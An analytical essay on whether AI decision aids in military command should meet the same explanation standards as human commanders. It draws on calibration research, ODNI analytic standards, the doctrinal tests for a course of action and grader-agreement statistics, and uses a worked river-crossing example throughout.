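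That evidence could have decided the matter even if the soldiers had weighed it correctly. Suppose that what they saw was six times as likely if the group were fighters as if they were civilians. If one in 20 groups seen there were fighters, the sighting would raise the probability that this group were fighters from 5% to 24%. If one in four were, it would raise it from 25% to 67%. A commander who explained the attack by citing only the digging and the weapon would have left out how common fighters were there, even though that made the difference.

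The second strike, in 2015, hit a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz and killed about 40 civilians. The intended target was a similarly shaped building nearby, which Taliban fighters occupied. US Central Command's investigation, published in 2016, blamed human errors compounded by process and equipment failures, and found that those involved had not known they were attacking a hospital. Kovite concentrates on an exchange before the strike, in which a member of the gunship's crew asked whether they had the right target and whether the people outside might be civilians. The person directing them from the ground replied that the Taliban controlled the compound, so the nine people there were hostile.

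Kovite calls this reply tautological and thinks the speaker would have been helped to notice the shortcut by better insight into his own reasoning. But the reply seems more like a reasonable argument about a different building. The speaker may have reported his reasoning accurately, and it may have been sound for the compound he had in mind. He had not checked that the crew was looking at the same compound, which was what they needed to know. Without knowing what he was thinking, anyone listening could have noticed that he had not answered the question and asked him to describe the building again.

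Kovite also discusses a decision that turned out well. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported an American missile launch, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to escalate the alert. He later explained that a real attack would have involved more than five missiles, that the system was new, that the warning had passed its checks suspiciously fast and that ground radar had not confirmed it. He also mentioned a "funny feeling" in his gut, which Kovite thinks is the more likely cause of his decision. Even if she is right, his other reasons were good, and a colleague could have checked the radar without knowing which reason had led him to decide as he did.

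### How often officials are right when they feel sure

People who cannot explain a judgment may still know how far to trust it. Researchers measure this as calibration. If someone is well calibrated, about 90% of the statements they consider 90% likely to be true are true. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, tested 1,894 military officers and civilian officials attending four military colleges and schools. They came from more than 40 NATO allies and partners, and made over 63,000 estimates of the probability that statements about international affairs were true, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

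| What the officials said | How often the statement was true |
|---|---|
| 90% likely | 57% |
| 10% likely | 32% |
| "Almost certain" | 68% |
| "Remote chance" | 12% |

When the students were completely certain, giving a probability of 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. All 19 groups were overconfident, and the bias appeared among both officers and civilians.

Friedman scored each person's accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and what turned out to be true:

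$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here *n* is the number of statements, *p* is the probability the person gave, and *o* is 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. A lower score is better, and someone who answered 50% to everything would score 0.25. The officials averaged 0.280, and 68% of them scored worse than 0.25.

The officials knew something about the subject, since the statements they considered more likely were true more often, but they lost the benefit of this knowledge by being too sure. If 57% of the statements are true, someone who always says 90% can expect a score of about 0.35, and someone who always says 60% can expect about 0.25 (lower is better). Friedman calculates that 96% of the officials would have scored better if they had been less certain about every answer.

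The officials also tended to overestimate the probability that a statement he gave them was true. He gave some participants a claim, for example that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, and gave others its opposite. The average probabilities for the two versions should have added to 100%, but they came to 110%. In a headquarters, a commander who asks "Is the enemy planning to withdraw?" may get a more confident yes than one who asks what the enemy is planning. Gorbett and colleagues used a similar check on language models.

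These were quick answers to a survey, so they measure intuition rather than the considered judgment of a staff that has spent days on a plan. Studies of written intelligence assessments, which Friedman reviews, have more mixed results. Mandel and Barnes found that 1,514 Canadian forecasts about the Middle East were underconfident. Miller found that American estimates of nuclear proliferation were overconfident at first but improved over time. Careful analysis may reduce overconfidence, but officials sometimes overstate the certainty of its conclusions when they report to decision-makers. According to Wavell Room, John Chilcot's inquiry into Britain's part in the Iraq war found that officials had presented judgments "with a certainty that was not justified".

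Friedman also tested a simple remedy by having some participants spend about two minutes before the survey reading about how overconfident earlier groups had been. Their average score was better, at 0.274 compared with 0.291 for the others, almost entirely because they gave more cautious answers. They still did worse than someone would by answering 50% every time. Each person took only one survey, so Friedman could not tell whether the improvement would last.

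## The argument that human command reasoning must meet a standard first

Commanders cannot always say what led them to a decision, and officers and officials often overestimate how much they know. If armies accept this from people, it is fair to ask what standard an AI decision aid's explanation should meet.

Suppose two officers review a decision aid's explanation for recommending the northern crossing, which lists the firm banks, the short approach road and the absence of enemy sightings. One officer considers this adequate because it gives the main reasons, as a commander would in a briefing. The other also wants to know why the aid didn't recommend the southern crossing. They could agree on every fact about the software and still disagree about the explanation, because they have different ideas of what an explanation of a command decision should include.

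The human-standards-first argument generalises from disagreements like this one:

1. To call an explanation adequate is to compare the reasoning it gives with a standard of good reasoning.
2. For command decisions, that standard has to come from good human practice.
3. Armed forces have not specified good practice rigorously, and they do not check whether commanders follow it.
4. Until they do, therefore, nobody has a firm basis for judging an AI explanation adequate or inadequate.

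This strong version is a reconstruction, since nobody appears to have published the whole argument, though several people have defended parts of it. Kovite, writing in War on the Rocks, doubts that people are as explainable as they think, but does not conclude that armies must bring human reasoning up to a standard before they judge AI. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argue that regulators who overestimate how transparent people are may expect too much of algorithms. They want consistent standards for both, but do not ask regulators to delay judging algorithms until people meet those standards.

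According to C4ISRNET's *Special operations forces need AI that can explain its decision process* (2022), Thomas Kenney, then chief data officer of US Special Operations Command, compared explainable AI to expecting a Navy SEAL team to explain its decisions after a deployment. He seems to have assumed that the SEALs' explanations were already good enough to serve as a standard for AI, which contradicts the third premise.

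### Equal standards, human standards first, and unexplained AI meanwhile

People who find the argument persuasive could easily run together three separate claims:

- Parity: commanders and AI aids deserve the same standard.
- Priority: armies must establish the human standard before they judge AI explanations.
- Interim permission: until then, armies may use AI aids without explanations.

Whether human command reasoning must meet a standard first is a separate question from whether humans and software should meet the same standard. An army could write one standard for both and start applying it to both on the same day. It could also define good command reasoning first and then decide to hold software to a stricter standard.

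The two claims do not justify interim permission, either separately or together. If nobody can judge explanations, an army has no grounds for calling an aid's explanation either adequate or inadequate. Similarly, an engineer who lacks an agreed method for rating bridges cannot conclude from this lack that tanks may cross. Whether to risk crossing depends on other factors, such as the depth of the river and whether there is another route.

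Treating software and human planners equally is even a reason not to allow unexplained AI recommendations before human reasoning meets a standard. Staffs question a human planner who recommends a crossing site, so equal treatment would mean questioning the software's recommendation too. The law of war also requires attackers to verify targets, whether or not anyone has written a standard for explanations.

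Australian doctrine does not yet set a standard for AI recommendations. Rather than waive requirements until it does, an article on The Cove proposes extra procedures for units to try. A second officer would have to approve AI-recommended strikes above a set level of risk to civilians. Operators would flag recommendations that came from a recently updated model or from data of unknown origin, and the unit would afterwards review any strikes based on AI recommendations.

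Interim permission needs a separate argument, and there are serious ones. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, points out that refusing to use AI may also be morally wrong where it could reasonably reduce civilian harm or protect friendly forces. This is a good reason to use an aid that has reduced harm in realistic trials, but it gives little support for using one whose effects nobody has measured.

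In *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, the Oxford philosopher Thomas Simpson compares commanders with hospital patients. Patients may refuse an AI's recommended treatment because nobody can explain the basis for it, even if this lowers their chance of recovery, because the risk is their own. Commanders take risks with other people's lives, so Simpson thinks they must not give up better results for the sake of a decision they can explain. In his view, they have a duty to follow an AI's plan if their military knows it would achieve the objective at less risk.

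Much depends on whether the military can know that an AI plan is less risky than the plans a person would have chosen. Simpson himself notes that nobody can tell this in advance when the plan is surprising, and that nobody can tell afterwards because the army will have tried only one plan. The commander would have to rely on the aid's general record. Simpson accepts that training cannot fully supply such a record, because a real enemy adapts. Commanders would therefore seldom be able to know that they had the duty he describes.

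He also treats explanation as a "softer" value that competes with success. The two conflict only if explaining takes up time or makes decisions worse. An explanation may save the brigade if it reveals that nobody has looked at the far bank.

### Judging explanations by their results

The first premise leaves out the possibility of judging an explanation by whether it helps people accept right advice and reject wrong advice. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, value explanations as practical tools for challenging a system, detecting its errors and limiting reliance on it. By that measure, the periscope heatmap was adequate if it helped the officer recognise a fishing boat, even though no officer reasons in heatmaps. Muralidharan and Savulescu likewise doubt that revealing an algorithm's inner workings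 is the best way to make its decisions trustworthy or open to challenge.

Testing by results works when someone can establish the right answer, but not when a plan trades one aim against another. If an explanation leads the staff to reject the northern crossing to spare the village, testers can count this as a caught error only if they have already decided that sparing the village was worth the delay, and that decision relies on a standard of good judgment.

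The first premise is therefore true of only some explanations. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) argued that researchers had barely addressed what makes an explanation of an automated decision a good one. There may be no single answer, because an explanation that helps an analyst identify a vehicle has to meet different standards from one that justifies a risk to civilians.

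### Whether the standard has to be human

The word "good" in the second premise is a problem because officers also have bad habits. Friedman could show that officers were overconfident because he scored their estimates with a mathematical rule. If he had used their usual practice as the standard, their overconfidence would have looked normal. To identify good practice, an army needs a criterion that does not come just from watching officers. Pfaff avoids a purely human standard by asking how well people and software together suit the situation they face.

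Another objection, suggested by Simpson's chapter, is that a human standard could reject the best advice. Experts at first thought AlphaGo's pivotal move against Lee Sedol was a mistake, and the program estimated the chance of a human playing it at one in 10,000. Simpson expects military aids to show similar "unpredictable brilliance" in the plans they offer. Because such plans go against accepted principles, he thinks a commander can judge them only by the AI's general reliability.

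Simpson's own example points to a different conclusion, that human practice can set a standard for how to justify a plan without dictating which plan to choose. An AI recommends sending a tank into a town where a commander would normally send infantry, because soldiers on foot can easily ambush tanks among buildings. Simpson suggests as a possible reason that there are probably no enemy infantry nearby, and the tank is fast and powerful enough to drive the enemy from positions they are still preparing near a crucial bridge. Any officer could follow this reasoning and send a scout to check for infantry. The plan breaks a rule of thumb, but the explanation shows why the danger behind the rule may be absent.

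A human standard is hardest to replace in judging aims. According to Simpson, AlphaGo would choose a 90% chance of a narrow win over an 89% chance of a crushing one, because its designers told it to maximise only the chance of winning. This does little harm in Go, but in the river crossing, a program built the same way might choose a plan with several hundred more casualties to raise the chance of success by one percentage point. Even with a perfectly accurate explanation of that choice, a person would still have to decide whether the program was pursuing the right aim.

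### What armies already specify and check

The third premise is too sweeping. Army doctrine sets out how a staff should compare plans, and courts ask what a reasonable commander would have concluded. Units also hold after-action reviews.

Existing standards for command reasoning specify procedures in more detail than they define what counts as a good reason. A staff can complete all seven planning steps and give speed twice the weight of exposure to artillery without saying why. The legal tests are also broad. Canada's test, quoted by the Lieber Institute, requires an "honest and reasonable expectation" of military advantage but does not set out how much evidence makes an expectation reasonable. Courts examine few decisions, usually because something has gone badly wrong. Armies have therefore defined only part of what makes command reasoning good, and they check it unevenly.

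That is enough to reject some explanations now, because recognising a bad explanation generally takes less agreement than certifying a good one. An explanation fails under any plausible standard if it cites a bridge that no longer exists, contradicts the aid's own data or treats an unobserved river bank as empty. The two officers who disagreed about the northern crossing could both reject the explanation for treating the unobserved bank as empty, without settling whether it should also have discussed the southern site.

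### Writing a standard and meeting it

Reviewers could compare an AI explanation with a written standard that few commanders had yet met, just as an army can score a soldier's shooting with a target and a scoring rule even if few of its soldiers shoot well. If reviewers had to wait until commanders met the standard, poor reasoning by commanders would protect software suppliers from criticism.

There are still good reasons to try a draft standard on people. If respected commanders keep failing it on decisions their peers consider sound, it may require something irrelevant, such as a long written justification during a firefight. If reviewers cannot agree whether a commander's account passes, they will probably have the same trouble with an AI's. An army could reasonably start with people, using exercises to find these problems and revise the draft, but it would not need to wait for the results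 before rejecting AI explanations with obvious faults.

### The case against a double standard

Philosophers have mostly debated whether AI and human decisions should meet the same standard of explanation. Zerilli and colleagues base their case for parity partly on evidence that people often misreport the causes of their decisions, and partly on how institutions treat those decisions. Appeal courts, for instance, are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was believable, even though nobody can inspect how the judge formed it.

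Zerilli and colleagues use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between three ways to explain behaviour. A physical explanation of a commander's choice would describe the chemistry of the brain. A design explanation would describe how the brain's parts work together. An intentional explanation would cite beliefs and aims. For example, the commander chose the southern site because she believed the enemy was watching the northern one and she wanted to save her bridging equipment. Courts and inquiries ask people only for intentional explanations. Zerilli and colleagues think AI explanations should generally be similar, such as a list of the main factors and how much each counted, or a statement of what would have changed the result.

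Commanders' staffs may make them defend their reasons aloud, but Zerilli and colleagues argue that a group may demand a reason without caring much about its quality. They cite a 1978 study by Langer and colleagues, in which people waiting for a photocopier were more likely to let someone push in if that person gave an empty reason, "because I have to make copies", than if they gave none. A copier queue is a poor model of a planning staff, but a tired staff might also be satisfied just to have heard a reason.

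Three experiments reported in Bonezzi (2022) suggest that people apply a double standard, demanding less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. The experiments don't show whether this difference is justified.

Zerilli and colleagues' main exception is for AI that becomes much more accurate and less biased than people. They think stricter rules would then probably be justified, to get the best out of it. Even by these critics' reasoning, armies that buy a decision aid because it outperforms their staff could therefore hold it to stricter rules.

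### Access to the design

The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who defend a double standard for human and AI decisions, use the example of Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed and killed 189 people. A faulty sensor on the Boeing 737 Max signalled that the aircraft's nose was too high, and automatic software pushed it down. An intentional explanation would say that the software "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it. This is accurate, but it omits the design's heavy reliance on a single sensor, which engineers needed to know about.

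Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that engineers can examine and change a program's design far more easily than anyone can examine or change a brain, so engineers are more responsible for that design and should normally have to explain more. Some programs may also have no intentional explanation. An image classifier might depend on a mathematical combination of pixels that people have no word for, so any statement about what it "believes" would be a guess.

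This is a good argument for giving engineers and investigators information about the design, but a weaker one for showing it to a commander who has about a minute to decide.

A headquarters is designed, as software is, so questions about design are appropriate for both. If a brigade crossed a river on a single scout's report, a competent inquiry would ask what the commander believed and who had arranged the reconnaissance that way. An inquiry can examine software more closely than people, partly because people have a right to privacy.

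### Reasons as commitments

Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, accepts that people can sometimes trust an AI without full transparency, since even purely human science can reach wrong conclusions. In earlier work, however, he argued that human opacity differs from AI opacity because people who give a reason for a decision also commit themselves to acting on it later, and others criticise them if they don't. A reason that was inaccurate at first can therefore become an accurate guide to what they will do.

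Follow-up studies of choice blindness offer some support. People who had defended a photograph they never chose tended to pick it when they saw the same pair again. In another experiment, participants received false feedback about their political views. Many accepted it, and the change in their views often lasted a week, especially among those who had given reasons for the view they mistook for their own.

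Suppose a commander says she rejected the northern site because nobody had observed the far bank. Her real reason may have been a bad experience on a similar river. If she has committed herself to the stated rule, her staff can expect her to ask about observation next time, and can object if she forgets. A program that produces explanations for a separate black box does not change how the black box makes decisions, so the explanations can cite observation every time while the black box continues to use something else.

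Peters' argument concerns future decisions, so it does not help an investigator who wants to know what caused a past one. Commitments can also preserve mistakes, as they did for the people who kept the wrong photograph. Language models complicate his contrast, because the reasons a model writes early in a conversation can influence what it writes later. That influence usually ends with the conversation, unless the software stores the reasons and gives them to the model again. The supplier may also replace the model.

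Peters therefore warns that if an aid gives reasons in the style of a colleague, people may assume it is committed to those reasons as a colleague would be, and trust it more than they should. An army could reduce this risk by telling users that a stated reason does not bind the system, and by testing whether the system applies the same reason in similar cases.

### Blame and punishment

Some people think a program should meet a higher standard than a commander because a court can punish the commander but not the program. Zerilli and colleagues reply that punishment exists because people have motives to behave badly. In their view, punishment brings people up to the standard of machines, which need no such incentive.

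Their reply covers deterrence but not answerability. After a strike kills civilians, an inquiry can make a commander defend the decision under oath, and the relatives can learn who was responsible. Punishing a commander for following an aid's advice makes little sense if the commander had no reasonable chance to judge it. Simpson imagines a ship's defensive gun that engages 1,000 targets in five seconds while an operator holds down a button. The operator formally approves every shot but could not have assessed them.

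Simpson extends this reasoning to advice. He thinks that if an army has authorised an aid and a commander uses it as instructed, the blame for a bad result moves mainly to the people and institutions that authorised it. He applies this even when the aid recommends something unsurprising that the commander might have chosen anyway. Commanders would also lose the credit for victories, and he expects a "post-heroic era" in which generals no longer win fame for brilliant decisions.

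Filler takes nearly the opposite view and wants the moral burden to stay with the people who decide when and how to use force. The disagreement depends partly on what the commander could have known. If the headquarters could not have detected the aid's fault, most of the blame belongs with those who approved the aid. If the screen showed that the last observation was two days old and the commander ignored this, Simpson's position is much harder to accept. An explanation can therefore affect who deserves blame, because it gives the commander a chance to notice the fault.

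Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, argue that decision-makers owe duties of consideration to the people their decisions affect, and that automated systems can lead them to violate these duties. In the river example, a commander who follows a score without knowing whether it took account of the villagers cannot be sure of having considered them. A commander who decides without software has the same duty and can also neglect the villagers, but an opaque score makes the neglect harder to notice.

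### Unfamiliar kinds of error

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, the philosopher Scott Hill accepts for the sake of argument that AI is as transparent as people are. He thinks it may still need to be more transparent, because the hidden part of its reasoning is different from the hidden part of human reasoning. The human part is stable and similar from person to person because people share a long evolutionary history. AI systems change quickly, and they learn from different data for different purposes. His extreme example is an AI that carries out an instruction by turning the universe into paper clips, which no human decision-maker would choose to do.

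More ordinary examples illustrate the point better for a headquarters. Stadelmann and colleagues describe a language model that was told a surgeon was a boy's father and then asked how the surgeon was related to the boy. It answered that the surgeon was his mother, which is the usual answer to a similar, well-known riddle about people who assume that surgeons are men. They also describe a hypothetical warning system that reports sudden changes but ignores slow ones. If the enemy moved a few vehicles a night to the northern bank, the system might give no warning for weeks while an experienced analyst grew worried.

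Hill is right that armies know more about human error than about AI error. Overconfidence, for example, is so common that a headquarters can expect it in its officers and plan for it. But predictable errors can still be terrible, and Hill's description of human opacity as relatively "safe" is hard to accept in war. Current AI models also share many errors, so they are less diverse than he suggests, though no easier for an officer to anticipate.

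His argument supports more testing of AI on odd cases, but it does not show that an explanation will reveal the oddity. An explanation did reveal it in the surgeon example. The model's explanation was that the riddle played on the assumption that surgeons are male, and anyone who reread the question would see that the model had answered a different one. An explanation from the warning system would not help, because the analyst has nothing to question when the system raises no alarm.

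### One flaw in every headquarters

Unlike a commander's blind spot, which affects one brigade, a flaw in a widely used aid can affect every brigade that relies on it. Suppose 20 brigades each face the same kind of decoy. If each commander decides independently and has a 10% chance of being fooled, the decoys will fool two commanders on average, and the chance that they fool ten or more is about seven in a million. Now suppose all 20 follow the same aid, which has a 10% chance of misreading this kind of decoy and, if it does, misreads it for every brigade. The average is still two, but there is a 10% chance that all 20 are fooled at once.

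Real commanders are less independent than this, because they learn the same doctrine and attend the same schools. The software can also create links between opponents. Stadelmann and colleagues warn about rival sides relying on similar aids, which they compare to one adviser working for everyone. An enemy with access to a similar model could use it to predict where the brigade was likely to cross.

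Zerilli and colleagues do not think wide influence justifies a separate standard for AI, because some people have wide influence too. A supreme court's ruling affects a whole country, and a leader who can deploy the armed forces affects even more people. They would set the standard by what is at stake, whether a person or a machine makes the decision. This is persuasive, but it affects which human an army should compare its software with. An aid used in 20 headquarters resembles a general who gives all of them the same advice, so its reasons deserve the scrutiny the army would give that general's.

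Explanations could limit the damage if headquarters shared what they learned from them with each other. All 20 screens might show the same mistaken reason, but only one officer would need to recognise the decoy and warn the others.

### Questions between colleagues

Officers can often explain themselves briefly because they share the same training. When an intelligence officer says that nobody has observed the far bank for two days, the commander knows which patrols should have gone there and what an enemy could have hidden in that time. Defence Connect's *From aye, aye to AI* argues that officers develop judgment over years by working decisions out from doctrine, and that a language model removes this work and takes no part in the training. An AI could write the same sentence as the intelligence officer without having done the checks a colleague would assume. On this view, treating AI and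 officers equally should not mean accepting equally short explanations from both.

*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) is more optimistic. It accepts that a machine cannot understand a mission as a person does, but suggests that it can have a working model of the objectives, constraints and commander's intent. Commanders could then become confident enough in it to delegate tasks within set limits. Some of this confidence could come from how the aid answers the follow-up questions that officers ask one another, such as what it would recommend if a bridge failed. The staff would need to check the answers against the facts, because they could not assume that the aid had an officer's training.

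Shared training also has a drawback, since people who have learned the same assumptions may not think to question them, as an outsider sometimes would. If a decision aid prompts the staff to explain why they ruled out a ford that every officer considers impassable, its lack of a military education may be useful.

Officers also cannot always count on sharing a background with the people who advise them. In The Cove's example, an ally's intelligence staff, whom the Australian commander has never met, has spent 16 hours building a picture of the target's movements. The commander has to ask the legal officer whether they are working to the ally's standard or Australia's.

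## What a common standard for human and AI reasoning would contain

If allied staffs and their software all had to state their reasons in the same way, a commander would not have to ask whose standard applied. Much of the content for such a standard already exists. US intelligence agencies have had written standards for analysis since 2007, and planning doctrine sets tests that every course of action has to pass.

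### How US intelligence agencies grade analysis

The intelligence standards came after the agencies failed to foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001 and, in 2002, misjudged Iraq's weapons programmes. In 2004 Congress passed a law demanding better analysis, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, responded with Intelligence Community Directive 203. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) is the revised directive. According to *IC Analytic Standards*, a government web page, the director approved the standards again in June 2023.

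The directive requires analysis to be objective, politically independent, timely and based on all available sources. It also sets nine "tradecraft" standards for how analysts present their reasoning. They must:

1. describe how good their sources are, including the age of the information and possible enemy deception
2. express uncertainty and explain what causes it
3. separate information from assumptions and judgments
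4. assess plausible alternatives
5. address what matters to the reader
6. argue clearly and acknowledge contrary information
7. explain any change from earlier judgments
8. make accurate judgments, without avoiding difficult ones
9. use maps, charts and other visuals where they help.

The third standard requires analysts to state any assumption that an argument depends on or that fills an important gap, and to explain what follows if the assumption is wrong. In the river example, an analyst who treated an unobserved bank as empty would have to tell the commander so.

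Analysts must express probability in a fixed vocabulary, in which "likely" means 55–80% and "very likely" means 80–95%. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (Mandel and Tetlock, 2018) describes the confusion that undefined terms can cause. In 1951, an intelligence estimate called a Soviet invasion of Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When the analyst Sherman Kent asked his colleagues what probability they had understood by the phrase, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

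The directive also separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the evidence and bars analysts from putting both in one sentence. A commander needs to know whether a 90% estimate that the northern bank is empty rests on ten patrols or on one old photograph.

Each agency must review its reports against these standards. *The ODNI Rating Scale issues abound* (van Gelder, 2019) describes the unpublished 26-page guide that graders use. Two graders agree on a mark for each standard, from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent), and add written comments, which a third person checks. For accuracy, the graders instead choose one of three labels, "unclear", "conditioned" or "unconditioned", which seem to describe how analysts word their judgments rather than whether the judgments came true.

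### What doctrine requires of a plan

Military planners apply a different set of tests. The Marine Corps Association's *Marine Corps Planning Web* lists five for a course of action:

| Test | Meaning | Question for the river crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable | It accomplishes the task and its purpose | Does crossing here get the brigade to its objective? |
| Feasible | Time, space and resources are sufficient | Is there enough bridging equipment? |
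| Acceptable | It is worth the cost | Is the gain worth the expected casualties? |
| Distinguishable | It differs from the other plans | Is the southern plan more than the northern one moved downstream? |
| Complete | It covers all the tasks | Who protects the bridge after the crossing? |

The U.S. Army's *Risk-Decision Methodology* also names suitability and feasibility among the Army's screening criteria. According to Marine Corps University, a plan then has to meet a second set of criteria that the commander chooses. In one of its training examples, a commander draws on "knowledge, expertise, experience, and judgment" to pick criteria that include speed, risk, supply, political considerations and likely casualties.

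These five tests apply to the plan, so a plan can pass them all even if the staff chose it for poor reasons. "Worth the cost" also does not specify how to measure the cost. The comparison table that follows can go wrong too, and a 2016 change to the U.S. Army's *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014) fixed errors in its guidance on how to weight criteria.

A small mistake in weighting can reverse the result. Suppose a staff ranks the two sites on speed and exposure to artillery, with 1 for the better site, and the lowest total wins. The north is faster and the south is less exposed. If speed matters more and counts double, the north scores 1 × 2 + 2 = 4 and the south 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, so the north wins. If someone mistakenly doubles exposure instead of speed, the north scores 5 and the south 4, so the south wins. The two tables look equally rigorous, and a reader can spot the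 mistake only if the staff has written down which criterion should count double.

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often staffs complete the planning steps or apply these tests. The Center for Army Lessons Learned warns, based on experienced officers' judgment rather than measurement, that when a staff does not know the steps well, early errors compound as planning continues.

### Six things a rationale should state

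The directive and the doctrinal tests together provide a short list of criteria that graders could apply to a rationale from either a staff or an AI decision aid.

| Element | What the rationale must state | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | What the plan is for, and what it gives up | Doctrine: suitable, acceptable |
| Facts and sources | The main facts for and against, each with a source and date | Directive: sources, contrary information |
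| Assumptions | Anything important that nobody has checked | Directive: assumptions |
| Confidence | The probability of a named event and, separately, how good the evidence is | Directive: uncertainty |
| Rejected alternatives | The best other option and why it lost | Directive: alternatives |
| What would change the decision | A finding or event that would reverse the choice | Directive: indicators |

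The aim has to come from doctrine because the directive bars analysts from shaping their work to favour a policy. Commanders have to choose between policies, so their rationales need to show what they are giving up and what they expect to gain. The list leaves out charts and consistency with earlier reports, which matter less for a single decision. It does not require an explanation of how a brain or a neural network works, so it can apply to both humans and AI.

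### Two invented rationales for the river crossing

Both of the following texts are invented. The first is from a brigade staff:

> We recommend the southern site. Two battalions must be across by first light on Thursday to take the road junction. Engineers checked the southern banks on Tuesday evening and found them usable. The northern site is too exposed, and there is a village on the far bank. We are confident that the enemy will react too late to stop us.

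The second is from an AI decision aid:

> The recommended site is the northern one, which scores 0.90. The banks are firm (engineer report, Monday 14:00) and the approach road is short (map data). No enemy forces have been sighted on the far bank (drone imagery). The southern site scores 0.70 because crossing there would take six hours longer. The recommendation would change if the approach road were blocked.

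| Element | Staff | AI aid |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Gives the objective and deadline, but not whether the slower crossing can meet them | Missing, so nobody can tell what a high score is good for |
| Facts and sources | One dated source, and none for "too exposed" | A source for each fact about the north, but no date for the drone imagery |
| Assumptions | Does not identify the enemy's slow reaction as an assumption | Does not disclose that it treats no sightings as no enemy |
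| Confidence | "Confident" could mean almost any probability | 0.90 of what? |
| Rejected alternatives | Names the north, with little evidence against it | Gives the south's delay, but not that it would spare the village |
| What would change the decision | Missing | Gives a blocked road, but not an enemy company on the far bank |

If graders gave a point for every element a rationale touched on, both rationales would get four out of six. Yet both leave out the unchecked assumption most likely to wreck the commander's plan. Van Gelder points out that adding up marks makes every standard optional, because a report can make up for terrible logic with good marks elsewhere. A better rule would fail any rationale that leaves out an assumption the decision depends on, whatever its other marks.

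Two sentences would fix the worst fault in each. The staff could write, "Based on one prisoner's statement, we estimate a 20% chance that the enemy reserve will reach the bank before we finish crossing. If it moves before midnight, we will recommend the north." The AI aid could display, "This recommendation assumes that no enemy company is on the far bank, which a drone last observed two days ago. If one is there, the northern score falls to 0.55 and the recommendation changes to the south."

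The commander would follow up on these differently, by asking the staff how much they trust the prisoner and by rerunning the aid with an enemy company on the bank to see whether the score falls to 0.55.

### Checking that graders agree

A standard is of little use if the same rationale passes with one grader and fails with another. Raw agreement is a poor measure of this, because two graders who tossed coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

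$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *pₒ* is the share of cases on which the graders agree, and *pₑ* is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Suppose two officers each pass half of 100 rationales and agree on 60. By chance, they would both pass 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% and both fail 25%, so they would agree on 50%. Kappa is (0.60 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.2, which is poor. Now suppose they each pass 90 and agree on 84. Their agreement is higher, but kappa falls to about 0.11 because two officers who pass nearly everything would agree on 82% by chance.

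The published tests of the intelligence standards use the intraclass correlation, a similar measure for numerical marks. By a common convention, values below 0.40 are poor and values of 0.60 or more are good. In the first experiment in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018) had 41 postgraduate students grade 27 reports on fictional intelligence problems. With three graders per report and no training, agreement was 0.29. In the second experiment, new graders first spent about 45 minutes marking a sample report in small groups, and agreement rose to 0.61. But that figure comes from only ten reports, and the true value could be anywhere from about zero to 0.89.

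In a larger experiment, reported in *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) gave 15 graders two hours of training and had them all mark the same 64 reports. The reliability of the marks was 0.37 for a single grader, 0.61 for the average of three graders and 0.90 for the average of all 15. Dropping the standard on visuals raised the figure for three graders to 0.76, nearly as much as doubling the number of graders would have. An army should therefore probably use at least three graders and a short list of standards. The graders in these experiments were academics and students, so it would also need to repeat the test with officers.

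Agreement does not show that the graders are right. Some of the 15 complained of box-ticking, and one said the marking guide "rewarded just putting headings and separating information". Three graders could all give high marks to a rationale because it had a heading for assumptions, without noticing that the important assumption was missing.

Language models make this worse because they are good at producing text in a required form. The survey *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) criticises researchers for blurring the difference between drafting a report and producing verified intelligence. In one evaluation it covers, models could draft structured reports, but none met analysts' standards on complex questions such as who was behind a cyberattack. Another system got 96% of its citations right. If each citation independently had a 4% chance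 of being wrong, about a third of rationales with ten citations would contain at least one error. Graders would have to open the sources as well as check that the rationale lists them.

### Checking that confidence is earned

If a rationale gives a probability, someone can later compare it with what happened. The Brier score, which Friedman used to test officials, averages the squared differences between probabilities and outcomes, so a lower score is better.

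Suppose a staff makes ten forecasts at 90% and six come true. Each correct forecast adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and each wrong one adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81:

$$\frac{6 \times 0.01 + 4 \times 0.81}{10} = 0.33$$

If the staff had said 60% each time, it would have scored:

$$\frac{6 \times 0.16 + 4 \times 0.36}{10} = 0.24$$

The staff would have improved its score to 0.24 by claiming less confidence. That is hardly better than the 0.25 it could get by answering 50% to everything, because the staff still could not tell which events would happen. If it had given 80% to the six events that happened and 20% to the four that did not, it would have scored 0.04.

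Ten forecasts can expose only severe overconfidence. If a staff's 90% forecasts come true 90% of the time, the chance of six or fewer successes in ten is about 1%, so a result that bad is a clear warning. But a staff whose 90% forecasts come true only 80% of the time would still get nine or ten right in 38% of such sets, so graders would need many more forecasts to detect that smaller degree of overconfidence.

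Nobody can grade a forecast about the crossing that the brigade did not attempt. But plans depend on many smaller events that someone will observe, such as whether a drone finds an enemy company on the far bank or whether the first battalion is across by 04:00. Both staffs and AI aids could give probabilities for these. Nobody can grade the aid's score of 0.90 until the supplier says which event it refers to.

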